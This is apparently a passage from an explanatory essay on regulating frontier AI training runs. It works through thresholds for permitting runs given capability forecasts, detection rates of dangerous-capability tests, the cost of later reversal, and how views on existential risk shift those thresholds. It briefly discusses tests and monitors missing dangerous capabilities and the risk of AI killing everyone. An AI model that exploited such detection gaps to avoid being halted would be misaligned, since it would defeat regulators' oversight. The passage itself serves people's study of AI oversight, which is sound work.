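The original forecast is worth acting on only if h + c is more than about 5.4 times v. If just 1 run in 100 would cross, the ratio of h + c to v has to be above 28. A weaker forecast also needs a higher ratio. Zhao and colleagues' best monitor caught 41% of failing training runs while flagging a fifth of healthy ones. At those rates, the regulator would stop about two runs that would cross for every 19 harmless ones, which falls just short of being worthwhile at a ratio of nine.

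Developers would need many past runs to know these rates. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes an attempt to measure them in 466 training runs of small models that learn a task abruptly. The forecasts raised no false alarms in 18 runs where the researchers had blocked the ability from appearing. That is encouraging, but 18 runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 15%. The features that kept false alarms down were also the ones that failed when the researchers changed the training conditions. An AI that alters a training recipe is likely to make a change of that kind.

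A regulator may also lean toward refusal because outsiders can see the damage from a missed crossing but usually not the benefits of a model that nobody trained. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) finds that a regulator who expects others to judge its decisions in hindsight will limit or delay approvals, even when it isn't waiting for new information. In effect, such a regulator sets v too low.

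### Errors in testing the finished model

Even a correct test result can come too late, because h is likely to grow the longer a model exists before the regulator halts it. Suppose v and c are each 1 unit. Suppose also that h starts at 2 units, for harm that no halt could undo, and grows by 3 units a month until the regulator acts. If testing takes two months, h is 8 and the regulator should refuse runs with p above 10%, as before. If testing takes two weeks, h is 3.5 and the cutoff rises to 18%, so the regulator could permit the run with a 16% chance of crossing. Fast, secure testing can therefore make up for a poor forecast, as long as the irreversible part of the harm is small.

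Tests can also miss a crossing altogether. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat the most dangerous ability that any test reveals as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level above the threshold, their model gives

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−r × (y − y\*))

Here y is the model's true level, y\* is the threshold and r is the sensitivity of the tests. For a gain threshold, y\* would be the old recipe's score plus the permitted gain. With an invented r of 0.5 per index point, the tests would catch 39% of models that are 1 point over the threshold and 86% of those 4 points over. If developers kept improving their models while the tests stayed the same, capability would pass the threshold by an average of 2 points before the tests detected it. At 12 points of progress a year, that is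 a lag of two months. Bova and colleagues recommend limiting this lag by building some tests near the current frontier and others well beyond it.

In their model, testing never overstates a danger. But a measured gain can be too high if the forecast for the old recipe was too low. Stopping a harmless AI model for that reason loses v + c, which is more than wrongly refusing the run before training would lose, because the developer has already paid for the run.

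These errors should make the regulator stricter before training. In an example with h still at 8, the tests miss 20% of crossings and wrongly stop 10% of harmless models, and using a missed model does another 40 units of harm. The average loss from an over-threshold model is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 48 = 16.8 units, and the average benefit from a harmless one is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The cutoff for p falls from 10% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 16.8), or about 4.5%. A run with a forecast gain of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 has a p of 6.7%, so the regulator should permit it if the later tests are perfect but refuse it if they have these error rates.

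Unclear standards make testing after training more disruptive. The Cato Institute complains that Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks before returning with new guardrails, although no one knew what had made it too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. A regulator could avoid some of this disruption by publishing the limit and the measurement method before the training run.

### What a later reversal is worth

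Economists have studied the same choice in other industries. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model an activity whose effect on society becomes known only after a firm starts it. The regulator can block the activity in advance, or allow it and later order the firm to undo it at a cost. They show that blocking is right only if the activity would do harm on average and the cost of undoing it is high enough.

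For example, suppose an activity is equally likely to be worth +2 or −3 in its first period, and continuing it adds five times that value. The first period loses 0.5 on average. Half the time the activity turns out well and continues, which adds 10. The other half of the time the regulator ends it, which loses a further k. The expected total is −0.5 + 5 − 0.5k, so the regulator should allow the activity if k is below 9, even though it does harm on average.

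If the possible values are +4 and −5 instead, the average is the same but the regulator should accept any k below 19. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive here because a wider range improves the good outcome, which the regulator can keep while ending the bad one. It had the opposite effect in the permit example because every harmless model there is worth the same v, so a larger error only makes a crossing more likely.

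The argument for waiting is therefore strong when an uncertain run might be unusually valuable and a halt would end the harm. If nobody can reverse the harm, k is effectively unlimited, and the regulator should block anything that does harm on average. The economists' regulator also learns nothing until the activity starts, whereas an AI regulator can ask for pilot runs.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren add that firms have an incentive to make reversal more expensive than it should be. Facebook bought WhatsApp with regulators' approval in 2014 and later began integrating the two platforms, which would make a breakup costlier. An AI developer could similarly build popular products on a new model, or use it to develop its successor, before the tests are finished, so a permit should prohibit both.

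A firm may also decide against a project that would benefit society if the project could later be reversed and the firm expects to keep little of the benefit. A developer might drop a harmless run because it fears being halted after it has paid for the training. Society then loses the benefit of the run, as it would after a false refusal, but the loss won't appear in the regulator's records. The economists suggest compensating the firm, perhaps only when the regulator orders a reversal.

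### Why people who agree on the forecast may still disagree

In drug approval, the best error rate depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, compared the harm to patients from approving an ineffective drug with the harm from rejecting an effective one. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that the best figure was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, where most patients will die without a new treatment, and 1.2% for prostate cancer.

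They also worked backwards from an approval standard to the costs it implies. A regulator that refuses a run when p is 16% but permits one when p is 6.7% is acting as if h + c were between about 5 and 14 times v. Others could then dispute that range directly.

Drug regulators can use data on how many people a disease kills, but Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the harms from AI involve deep ambiguity, so experts may not agree on the odds. Two people might agree that a disaster would cost 100,000v, but one might think that 1 crossing in 1,000 leads to a disaster and the other 1 in 100,000. Their values for h are then 100v and v. If c equals v, one would refuse a run when p is above 1% and the other when p is above 33%. They would disagree about the run with a 16% chance of crossing, even if both fully trusted the forecast.

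Developers have their own reason to accept more risk, because they may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists this inability to pay as one of four factors in choosing between regulation in advance and liability afterward. *Certified Safe* (2024) applies the point to frontier AI, where damages could bankrupt the company responsible. A developer that expected to pay for only 1 unit of harm would use a cutoff of 33%, even if the harm to everyone else were much larger.

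Some of the disagreement is about v. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that waiting is harmful because 170,000 people die every day, many from causes that superintelligent AI might eliminate. In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

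That calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it greatly overstates the harm of refusing a single run. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is often several years if the initial risk is high. He also counts only people alive today, and someone who gives weight to future generations would put h much higher, since extinction would prevent those future lives too. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, finds the case for speed abhorrent in the present circumstances.

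For many settings of his model, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In terms of the inequality, this means accepting the risk of training and relying on control of the finished model. This approach works only if h is small, and AI Futures Project doubts that people can recover from a failure at that stage. The group contrasts its example limit of a 1% existential risk per month with US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

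Better forecasts can settle some cases even when people disagree about the values. In the worked example, when the standard deviation is 3 points, the decision depends on whether h + c is above or below 5.3 times v, and reasonable people could easily disagree about that. At 1 point, the regulator should permit the run unless h + c is more than about 740 times v. Meeting the aviation figure as a limit on p itself would require a standard deviation of 0.5 points or less, and even that wouldn't be enough if there were a 5% chance that the scaling law breaks down.
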